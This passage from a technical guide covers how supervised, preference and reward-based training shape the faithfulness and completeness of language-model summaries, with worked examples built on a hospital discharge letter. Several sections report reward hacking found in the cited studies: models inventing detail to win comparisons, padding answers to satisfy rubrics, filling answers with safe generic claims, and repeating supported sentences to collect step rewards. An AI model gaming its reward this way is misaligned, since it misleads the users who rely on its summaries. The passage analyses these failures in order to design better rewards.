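The first two examples have no instruction about the balance, so they train the default. The other two differ only in their instruction. Each instruction should appear in several paraphrases, some in the system prompt and some in the user's message. The developer should hold a few paraphrases out of training for testing.

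The training set should also include general instruction data, since Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this prevents most of the forgetting. If the model already writes good answers sometimes, the developer can sample several and train on the best, as in ReSet. The developer should select for both precision and coverage, and should grade the final test with a different judge from the one used for selection.

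That test should include whole formats that the model hasn't trained on. A model trained on discharge letters could be tested on phone call transcripts, laboratory tables and emails, and asked for minutes or a filled-in form as well as summaries. Without new formats, a high score may only mean that the model has learned the layout of the references. The same question is open for the small models that Santillana fine-tuned on Formula 1 facts. On each format, the developer should check the model's precision, coverage, wrongly declined questions and answers to ordinary requests without a source, both before and after training. If precision improves on letters but not on phone calls, the model has probably learned a habit specific to letters, and the next round of training needs a wider range of sources.

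## What preference training rewards

An example answer gives a model something to imitate, while the pairs in preference training also show what a slightly worse answer looks like. But raters often choose without giving a reason, so the data doesn't show whether the preferred answer was better supported, more complete or just longer.

Most methods turn these choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and assumes that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

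$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that scores 1 higher than the other is chosen 73% of the time. Developers train a reward model by finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If $y^+$ is the preferred answer in a pair and $y^-$ the rejected one, this means minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$.

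DPO relies on the earlier result that, at the optimum of KL-penalised training, the difference in reward between two answers equals $\beta$ times the change in their log-odds. Putting that into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Because each probability is for a whole answer, training on a preferred summary with eleven supported claims and one invented claim tends to make all twelve more likely. Only other preference pairs can correct this.

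### When raters notice detail before errors

Suppose raters compare two summaries of the hospital letter that are identical except for one extra detail in the fuller version. They notice the detail 80% of the time, and when they notice it, they check it against the letter a quarter of the time. Raters who notice the detail pick the fuller summary unless a check shows that the detail is unsupported. The other raters pick at random.

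An unsupported detail then wins $0.8\times0.75+0.2\times0.5=0.7$ of the comparisons, and a supported one wins $0.8+0.2\times0.5=0.9$. The Bradley–Terry reward for adding the detail is the log-odds of winning. The last column shows how often a model would write the fuller version after training with $\beta=0.5$, if it wrote each version half of the time before:

| Added detail | Comparisons won | Reward for adding it | Frequency after training |
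|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 90% | 2.20 | 99% |
| Unsupported | 70% | 0.85 | 84% |

The reward is positive for both supported and unsupported detail, though higher for supported detail, so the model learns to add detail even when it has to invent some. Unsupported details would lose on average only if raters checked more than half of the details they notice. Hiring more raters with the same habits would only make the 70% estimate more precise.

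The comparison also doesn't record how bad an error is. In the clinical letter, the penalty for an unsupported claim was nine times the credit for a supported one, but when a rater rejects a summary because of a dangerous error, the rejection still counts as only one vote.

### Early evidence on coverage and length

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train a reward model and then a summariser. Raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The new summariser beat the supervised model on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. Its summaries were also longer, which accounted for about a third of its lead.

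The gain in coverage fits the calculation above, but accuracy improved too. One reason may be that the researchers trained the raters closely enough that raters agreed with them 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. The summaries also had to stay under 48 tokens, which leaves little room for invented detail.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined length more closely, using Llama-7B and three sets of preference data. They sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. They also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Other language models then compared the answers with those of the starting model:

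| Preference data | Mean tokens before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from preferences. The judges may have favoured longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because the WebGPT model trained on length alone averaged just 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty steered the model towards more descriptive answers. They didn't check the added text against a source, so their results show a pressure to write more but don't show how much of the added text was unsupported.

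### Length and vagueness in newer reward models

More recent work separates length from other features by rewriting answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made pairs in which one answer was wordier, vaguer, more technical, more flattering or more list-like than the other. They compared the choices of four reward models and three general-purpose models with the majority vote of three people. The models chose the wordier answer 60.1% of the time and the more list-like answer 89.5% of the time. Across all five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's on an average of 39.4% of pairs.

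Vagueness and jargon caused the most disagreement among the reward models, at more than 50% each. In this study, a vague answer makes many general claims, such as that exercise "supports health", instead of a few specific ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise such claims less because they are hard to contradict. A model trained on such ratings could keep high precision while leaving out the doses and dates that a doctor needs.

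People didn't favour these features nearly as strongly. On the rewritten pairs, the features correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. In the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer didn't have one. Reward models seem to have greatly amplified modest tendencies like this.

Reward models now differ in the direction of their length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested them on school mathematics problems, where both short and long answers can be correct. An older model rewarded extra length, while some state-of-the-art models penalised it. Developers therefore need to test the reward model they intend to use. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test set for this purpose from real comparisons in which people preferred the shorter or less formatted answer.

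### Honesty and helpfulness before and after training

Preference training does not always make a model less accurate. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) tested models before and after such training in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* The model played a guide who knew how much each colour and pattern added to a mushroom's taste. A tourist would pick one of three mushrooms after hearing a single statement from the guide, such as "Spots are +1". A true statement could be useless, and a false one could help if it led the tourist to a tastier mushroom. Since the prompt contained all the values, honesty here meant agreement with a source.

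When the models chose freely among 30 statements, the chat versions chose true statements and helpful statements more often. Llama 2 70B went from 41% to 59% true statements and from 51% to 74% helpful ones. Mixtral 8x7B went from 63% to 91% true and from 61% to 72% helpful.

A second experiment forced the conflict by offering the model one statement, which it could make or withhold. Liu and colleagues fitted its choices with

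$$U=\lambda\,U_{\text{helpful}}+(1-\lambda)\,U_{\text{honest}}$$

so $\lambda=1$ means that only helpfulness matters. For Mixtral, $\lambda$ fell from 1.00 in the base version to 0.08 in the chat version. However, an instruction to tell only the truth raised the chat version's $\lambda$ to 0.28, the wrong direction. Asking it to reason before answering also undid much of the gain in the first experiment, where its true statements fell from 91% to 57% and its helpful ones rose from 72% to 83%.

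These models are old, and the chat versions had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so preference training may not explain all of the results. The researchers also had to discard about a third of the chat versions' plain answers in the first experiment because of their format. Still, the results count against the view that preference training must make models less honest to make them more helpful. Zahraei and colleagues found more silent reversals after DPO, but that training used different preference data, and what the preference pairs reward probably matters more than the training method.

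### Removing the advantage of length

An obvious remedy is to balance the data so that the longer answer wins about as often as the shorter one. When Singhal and colleagues did this, the results were disappointing:

| Preference data | Correlation of reward with length, before → after balancing | Accuracy at predicting choices, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 → −0.13 | 61.5% → 52.6% |
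| Stack | 0.55 → −0.09 | 70.0% → 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 → 0.62 | 80.0% → 73.1% |

On WebGPT, the balanced reward model did little better than guessing, so the original model had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, balancing lowered accuracy and barely reduced the correlation with length.

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) assumes that a reward is the sum of a quality part and a length part, and combines balanced sampling with a penalty in the reward model's loss. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added pairs in which the rejected answer was rewritten to show the unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by about 4 or 5 points for flattery and lists, where the correction went too far.

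Penalising length directly can make a model less accurate and more confident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B against a current reward model, with and without a penalty for each token. The strongest penalty reduced the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right, as discrimination fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which makes an answer look more confident to the reward model.

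Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not fall, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have considered the penalty a success.

### Rating support separately

Length is only a proxy for whether an answer's claims are supported, which developers can also label directly. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) observes that ordinary preference training can increase false claims because its rewards favour longer and more detailed answers. The method keeps the usual preference pairs for general quality and, for requests that call for facts, adds separate pairs that favour the more accurate answer. The resulting models were more factual and followed instructions about as well as before. But summaries have to be checked against the letter, and FLAME checks claims against outside knowledge, so it would accept B's sentence about doxycycline and sunlight.

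*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trains models on questions paired with passages that contradict well-known facts. The preferred answer follows the passage, and the rejected one follows the model's memory. Training on these pairs made several open models considerably more faithful to the passages. Zahraei and colleagues later used pairs much like these to repair Tulu-3. Such pairs teach a model which source to use but not how much of it to include, so a model could do well on them and still write incomplete summaries.

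Rating support and coverage separately takes into account both whether an answer is limited to the input and whether it is complete. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) used a language model as the rater and asked it to score each summary for coherence, accuracy and coverage before choosing one. In the example in its prompt, one summary gets 9 for accuracy and 6 for coverage, while the other gets 4 and 8. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses nearly the same definitions. But if the training data keep only the final choice, they don't show the scores or how the rater weighed them.

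### Choosing pairs by a weighted score

Developers can choose how much weight to give completeness and how much to give staying within the input. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* for an unusual task, in which a model reconstructs a short text from another model's activations for the text's last token. As in summarising, a reconstruction can leave out content or invent it.

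The model wrote eight reconstructions of each text, and a program scored them on three counts. *Gist* and *detail* measured how well another model could answer a question about the text from the reconstruction alone. *Lexical fidelity* measured the overlap in names and numbers, as an F1 score. The program paired the best reconstruction with the worst if their weighted scores differed by more than 0.2. These are the results after one round of DPO with different weights:

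| Weights (gist / detail / lexical) | Gist | Detail | Lexical fidelity | Highly repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 / 0 | 0.341 | 0.417 | 0.211 | 4.8% |
| 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.3 | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 | 4.6% |
| 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.7 | 0.311 | 0.400 | 0.241 | 7.4% |
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 | 1.2% |

Raising the lexical weight from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.7 improved lexical fidelity from 0.211 to 0.228 and 0.241, while gist fell from 0.341 to 0.334 and 0.311. But lexical fidelity had been 0.232 before DPO, so most of this improvement recovered what was lost during DPO. These appear to be single training runs, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

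The fall in lexical fidelity to 0.211 is surprising because, whatever the weights, the program never paired a preferred reconstruction with a rejected one that had higher lexical fidelity, when it could score both. The cause may be longer outputs, which contain more names and numbers that could be wrong. In another of the paper's tests, reconstructions of Wikipedia passages contained about as many correct names and numbers after DPO as before, but more wrong ones.

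Training only on the preferred reconstructions, without the rejected ones, gave the best lexical fidelity (0.245) but hardly improved gist (0.257). So most of the gain in gist came from comparing preferred reconstructions with rejected ones, and the side effects probably did too.

Another test used one-sentence summaries of patients' notes. After four rounds of DPO, the model's score for recovering the main complaint rose from 0.38 to 0.51, but its accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 0.96 to 0.70, no better than guessing without the text. Zhao and colleagues note that the rewards seldom covered such attributes. Accuracy on allergies could fall in the same way if the score for a discharge summary doesn't specifically include them.

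### One pair from the discharge letter

A rater asked to pick the better summary overall would probably choose B over C, because B has twelve claims to C's eight, gives the date she went home and includes a useful warning about sunlight. Training on that label makes B's wording more likely, including the invented mention of a district nurse.

Now suppose the rater checks both summaries against the letter. B has a precision of 0.75 and a coverage of 0.9, and C has 1.0 and 0.8. The label then depends on the weights:

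| Weight on precision | Weight on coverage | Score of B | Score of C | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.870 | 0.840 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.825 | 0.900 | C |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.980 | C |

C wins when precision's weight is above about 0.29. With a minimum difference of 0.2, as in the activation study, only the last row would produce a training pair.

Preferring C to B has a drawback too, because it discourages the model from including the discharge date, which B states correctly. Many pairs like this would teach the model that shorter summaries are better. A corrected summary, D, avoids this. It leaves out B's claims about sunlight and fever and replaces the district nurse with the patient's daughter, so it states all ten facts and nothing else. The developer can then train on one pair that prefers D to B, which mainly teaches the model to make only claims the input supports,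 and another that prefers D to C, which teaches it to include all the facts. D is shorter than B but longer than C, so neither a preference for shorter answers nor one for longer answers can explain both labels.

### Signs that the pairs teach the wrong thing

Some problems show up in the pairs before training, and others only in the trained model's answers:

| What the model may be learning | Sign in the pairs | Sign after training |
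|---|---|---|
| Length | The longer answer wins well over half of the time | Answers grow without covering more facts, and the reward hardly rises among answers of similar length |
| Omission | Preferred answers state fewer relevant facts, or decline questions that the source answers | Precision rises while the number of supported claims per answer falls |
| Silent correction | When the source contradicts common knowledge, the preferred answer follows common knowledge without mentioning the change | The model reports documents accurately when they confirm what it has learned, but much less often when they don't |

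A reward model can learn the wrong preference even from pairs that look balanced. In the data that Singhal and colleagues used, the longer answer won only slightly more often, yet the reward models' scores rose strongly with length. Testing a reward model on a fixed set of answers can also miss problems. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction to a reward model can get identical results on such a set and still improve one starting model while making another worse. They recommend training at least two different starting models, or having each write several answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest, and then measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. The developer of a summariser would also measure precision and coverage.

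## Designing a reward for long answers

In preference training, raters' choices determine which kinds of answers a model learns to produce. Developers who compute a reward instead have to write their criteria for a good answer as a formula. Training then favours whatever scores highest, including answers the developers did not anticipate.

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of $N$ answers, and each answer $i$ gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average:

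$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_j$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Some versions also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the three summaries of the hospital letter form a group. If the reward is precision, A and C each get +0.08 and B gets −0.17, so training encourages A as much as C. If the reward is coverage, A gets −0.30, B gets +0.20 and C gets +0.10, so training encourages B most, including the district nurse it invented.

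### Rewards that measure one side

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) introduced an early reward for precision in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They trained summarisers using scores from an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. The model compared each summary directly with its article, so the reward didn't depend on reference summaries that might go beyond their sources. But they warned that better consistency could make summaries less informative or more *extractive*, meaning closer to copies of the article's sentences.

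A reward for coverage caused the opposite problem in *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to watch a short video and list the emotions of the person in it. The scoring method ignored synonyms, so redundant words were not penalized, and each extra word might match a correct label. The model learned to write long lists of emotions.

They tried three penalties. If the model lists $n$ words, the correct list has $m$, and $n$ is larger than $m$, the reward is multiplied by one of these factors:

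$$\frac{1}{n-m+1}\qquad\frac{m}{n}\qquad\frac{\log m}{\log n}$$

For six words against three labels, the factors are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.61. In a follow-up, *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), all three penalties stopped the overlong lists and lowered the model's score only slightly, from 68.39 without a penalty to 67.60, 67.79 and 68.05, in the same order. The strictest penalty made the reward deteriorate, so the researchers preferred the other two. The logarithmic penalty is supposed to be the loosest, but if there is only one correct label, $\log m$ is zero and a single extra word removes the whole reward.

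If a summary makes $n$ claims, of which $S$ each state a different one of the $m$ relevant facts, its coverage is $S/m$. Under the middle penalty, the reward equals coverage for summaries with up to $m$ claims. For longer ones, the penalty multiplies coverage by $m/n$, which gives $S/n$, the summary's precision. B would score 0.75 and C 0.80, which is the right order. But a penalty on length only limits how much a model guesses, and doesn't discourage guessing below the limit. C could add two wild guesses without lowering its reward, because it would still have only ten claims.

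### Whether checklists favour exhaustive answers

Many developers now compute rewards from *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. HealthBench, for example, has 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics that physicians wrote. Another language model, the *grader*, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $s_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the usual reward is

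$$R=\frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

This is weighted coverage. It can give the penicillin allergy more weight than the discharge date, but an unsupported claim doesn't lower the score unless a criterion forbids it.

Such criteria are uncommon. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 criteria from a large collection used for training. Those that rewarded an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalised errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. On HealthBench the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. The researchers point out that it is easy to list what a good answer should mention, but hard to list all the ways an answer could be false or go off topic.

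Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical questions with an accurate grader. Three leading models then judged its answers against those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The researchers caution that this evidence is correlational, since they didn't change the rubrics to see whether the decline would stop.

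Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, did change the reward, using the same model and the same collection of medical questions. Their reward, FORK, combines rubric coverage with a precision score in an F-score. Precision here is the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. To judge necessity, each criterion has one unit of credit, which it divides equally among the sentences that address it. A sentence needs enough credit in total to count as necessary, so five sentences that repeat the same advice may all fail. A true sentence that no criterion calls for also lowers the score, which makes this stricter than counting supported claims. GPT-5.4 judged the final answers:

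| Reward | Rubric coverage (%) | Precision (%) | Average length | Preferred to the original model's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1 |
| Rubric coverage with two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3 |
| Grader's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4 |
| FORK, $\beta=1$ | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0 |

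Rewarding coverage alone made the answers almost four times as long and nearly halved their precision. FORK kept most of the gain in coverage with answers less than half as long. This comparison is much better evidence that the missing penalty caused the problem.

The two general criteria required every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They hardly helped, probably because an answer with twenty bad sentences and an answer with two both fail them, so removing eighteen bad sentences would not raise the reward. FORK scores each sentence separately, so removing any bad sentence raises the reward.

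The result held on HealthBench, where coverage was about the same with FORK (25.2%) as with the plain rubric reward (25.9%), but the judge preferred the answers to the original model's far more often with FORK (74.1%, compared with 7.1%). On a set of science questions, coverage fell from 64.4% to 58.9%, so the improvement can come with a larger loss of coverage. No people judged the answers in any of these comparisons.

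Rubric training can also shorten answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), the average answer fell from 683 tokens to 364 after training with the paper's own rubric method, and to 425 with rubrics written by people. The paper notes that a shorter answer may still exploit the reward in other ways. The studies by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Ryu and colleagues used the same base model and largely the same rubrics, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. Rubrics that mostly reward including content can lead to exhaustive answers, but developers should check whether this happens with their own model.

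### A reward with three parts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a model to write long factual answers with a reward for precision, detail and relevance. VeriScore, the claim checker that uses web searches, counted the claims in each answer. If $F$ of $T$ claims are supported, the reward is

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,I$$

where $I$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the base model's and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the importance of detail and relevance.

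Consider an answer with four claims, all supported, and another with 40 supported claims out of 50. Leaving out the relevance term, their rewards are:

| $\lambda$ | 4 of 4 | 40 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.784 |
| 0.01 | 0.816 | 0.821 |
| 0.1 | 0.961 | 1.156 |

The long answer's reward overtakes the short one's when $\lambda$ is about 0.0075. Because of the logarithm, each additional supported claim adds less to the reward, so going from four claims to eight adds about six times as much as going from 40 to 44.

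Chen and colleagues added the 1 in $T+1$ to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalises very short answers. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.5, and an answer with only supported claims needs nine of them to reach 0.9. The reward therefore favours some detail even when $\lambda=0$.

Chen and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and generated 7,000 questions with another model. For each of 3,000 questions, the base model wrote ten answers with written reasoning, and the researchers used the most precise one for supervised fine-tuning. They then trained the model with GRPO on the other 4,000 questions, using four answers per question. Much of the work went into checking claims quickly enough, and the researchers cut the checking time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds, using 32 graphics processors for the checker alone.

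They tested the model on six sets of factual questions and varied the parts of the reward. GPT-4o judged the win rate, the share of answers it preferred to the base model's:

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
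| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

(All columns are averages over the six sets, so the precision figures differ slightly from the ratios of the claim counts.)

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone leads to shorter, less detailed answers, but their own run with that reward had the opposite result, with supported claims rising from 23.5 to 30.0. The win rate fell to 43.5%, which they attribute to facts less relevant to the question. The $T+1$ in the reward may have helped keep answers from becoming very short.

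Adding the detail reward raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell further, to 36.9%. This makes sense if the model was filling its answers with safe general statements. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment answered that he was an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

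The relevance reward raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, but it lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one per answer. With all three rewards and $\lambda=0.1$, the model wrote 88% more supported claims than the base model and fewer unsupported ones. However, its win rate fell to 45.7% because the small bonus for relevance didn't fully offset the large one for detail.

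The effect of the smaller detail weight is surprising because, at $\lambda=0.01$, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, the same as raising precision by a fifth of a percentage point. Chen and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so some of the difference between the second and third rows may be chance.

### Reasoning models and the comparison with DPO

The same tests show how far general preference can diverge from accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models with similar models that don't write out their working first. They also trained a DPO version of Llama. Each win rate compares a model with its counterpart or base model:

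| Model | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4 | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3 | 27.3 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0 | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7 | 27.0 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| Llama after supervised fine-tuning | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| Llama after fine-tuning and DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Llama after fine-tuning and GRPO, $\lambda=0$, $\mu=0.1$ | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

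The reasoning models were 13.1 and 10.3 points less precise than their counterparts. QwQ gave more supported facts, while R1 gave fewer. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause was reinforcement learning on mathematics and code that didn't target factual accuracy, but they didn't test this. Both models are also now old. As the judge, GPT-4o still chose the reasoning models' answers in most cases. A judge of overall quality can therefore help keep answers relevant, but it can't replace a separate check of the claims.

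For DPO, the researchers formed 3,700 pairs of answers that differed in precision by more than 0.1 and in length by no more than about 10%. DPO nearly matched GRPO's precision, but its win rate was 37.8%, compared with 54.4% for GRPO. The researchers credit GRPO's fuller reward and its use of answers that the model writes during training. The ablations suggest that the reward mattered more. The DPO pairs reflected precision but not relevance, and GRPO with the precision reward alone reached a win rate of 43.5%, only 5.7 points above DPO. Adding the relevance reward accounted for the other 10.9 points of the gap.

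The final model's win rate was above 50% on five of the six sets and 47.1% on the sixth, a set of especially difficult questions. On that set, precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%. Chen and colleagues used different checking models for training and testing. For the final judging, they replaced the small Llama model from training with GPT-4o. But both checkers followed the VeriScore method, and no human verified the results, because checking one long answer costs about $4.

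### Adapting the reward to a supplied source

All of these claims came from a model's memory, and the checker compared them with the web. For the hospital letter, $F$ should instead count the claims that the letter supports. B's sentence about sunlight would then increase $T$ but not $F$.

The detail term needs a bigger change because it counts any supported fact, as F1@K does. For a letter, the developer can instead list the relevant facts and reward coverage of them. Ryu and colleagues mention that Jhaveri and colleagues earlier did something similar for clinical notes, using an F1 reward that combined precision against the doctor–patient conversation with coverage of its claims.

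The relevance judge should receive the letter as well as the request. Otherwise, it may rate B as more helpful than C because of B's additions.

The best weights will also differ. Chen and colleagues' reward has an inclusion threshold, like F1. Adding a claim that the source supports with probability $p$ raises the expected reward, apart from the relevance term, only if

$$p>\frac{F/(T+1)}{1+\lambda(T+2)\log\frac{F+2}{F+1}}$$

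For summary C, the threshold is 0.89 when $\lambda=0$, 0.88 when $\lambda=0.01$, 0.80 when $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.43 when $\lambda=1$. The clinical letter needed a threshold of 0.9, so $\lambda$ should be very small there. But the threshold also depends on the answer so far. If only five of a summary's ten claims are supported, the threshold falls to 0.45 even with $\lambda=0$, so the reward encourages more guessing when the model has already made many mistakes.

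A reward of +1 for each supported claim and −9 for each unsupported one would keep the threshold at 0.9. But a model that is less than 90% sure of every claim would do best by writing nothing.

### Checking each step against the source

Rewarding only the final result can leave the path to it unsupported. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, studied models that answer questions from supplied passages and write out their reasoning. They checked whether the passages supported each step. In their test set, 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one unsupported step still reached the correct answer. (They chose these traces because automatic judges disagreed about them, so the figure may not be typical.)

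They then trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO. One version received a reward only for its task score. The other also received a reward from a model trained to check individual steps. Two larger models rated how many steps the passages supported:

| Model and reward | Task score, questions needing several facts | Supported steps, rated by Qwen | Supported steps, rated by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
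| 1.7B, before training | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B, task score | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B, task score and steps | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B, before training | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B, task score | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B, task score and steps | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8B, before training | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B, task score | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B, task score and steps | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

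Training with the task reward alone more than doubled the smallest model's task score but lowered its support rating from 67.7 to 63.6. The 8B model's support rating also fell slightly, while the 4B model's rose slightly, so the task reward alone doesn't always reduce support. Adding the step reward gave the best scores in every column, though the margin was small for the larger models. Models from the Qwen and Gemma families had also labelled the data used to train the step checker, so some of the improvement may reflect agreement with those judges.

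A model can also game a reward for reasoning steps. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave +1 for each sentence of reasoning that the supplied text supported and −1 for each that it didn't, provided the final answer was correct. Their model began writing supported sentences that added nothing. In the hospital example, a model could earn three points by writing that the patient had pneumonia, that pneumonia was the reason for her stay and that she had come in because of pneumonia.

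The reward includes a penalty for repeating earlier sentences. For each new sentence, a program finds the most similar earlier one, and if the similarity exceeds 0.9, it deducts 0.2 for each time the model has repeated that earlier sentence. The penalty can't push a supported sentence's score below zero, so repeating a supported sentence never scores worse than writing a false one. A separate penalty covers repeated phrases.

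Their full method also cuts the reasoning off at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue again from that point. The two continuations share the same beginning, so a difference in reward reflects what came after it. The table shows support for the final answer and its accuracy, both in percent, averaged over five sets of questions with source passages:

| Model | Before training: support / accuracy | GRPO, correct answers only | Full method |
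|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

Rewarding answers only for correctness had inconsistent effects. It lowered support for Qwen3-1.7B's answers by 8.3 points and barely improved their accuracy. For the DeepSeek model, it improved support for the final answers but reduced their accuracy, which is odd because the reward was based on correctness. Support for that model's written reasoning also declined during training.

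On the DeepSeek model, removing the penalty for empty sentences reduced support by only 1.9 points and accuracy by 1.2. Removing the cut-and-continue procedure reduced support by 12.6 points and accuracy by 8.0. The penalty may still have removed many empty sentences, but these tests scored only the final answers, so they don't show how many.

For a summary, scoring each claim separately would let the model learn which of B's claims were wrong. Each relevant fact should earn credit only once, so that the model isn't rewarded for repetition.

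### A checklist of facts the model already knows

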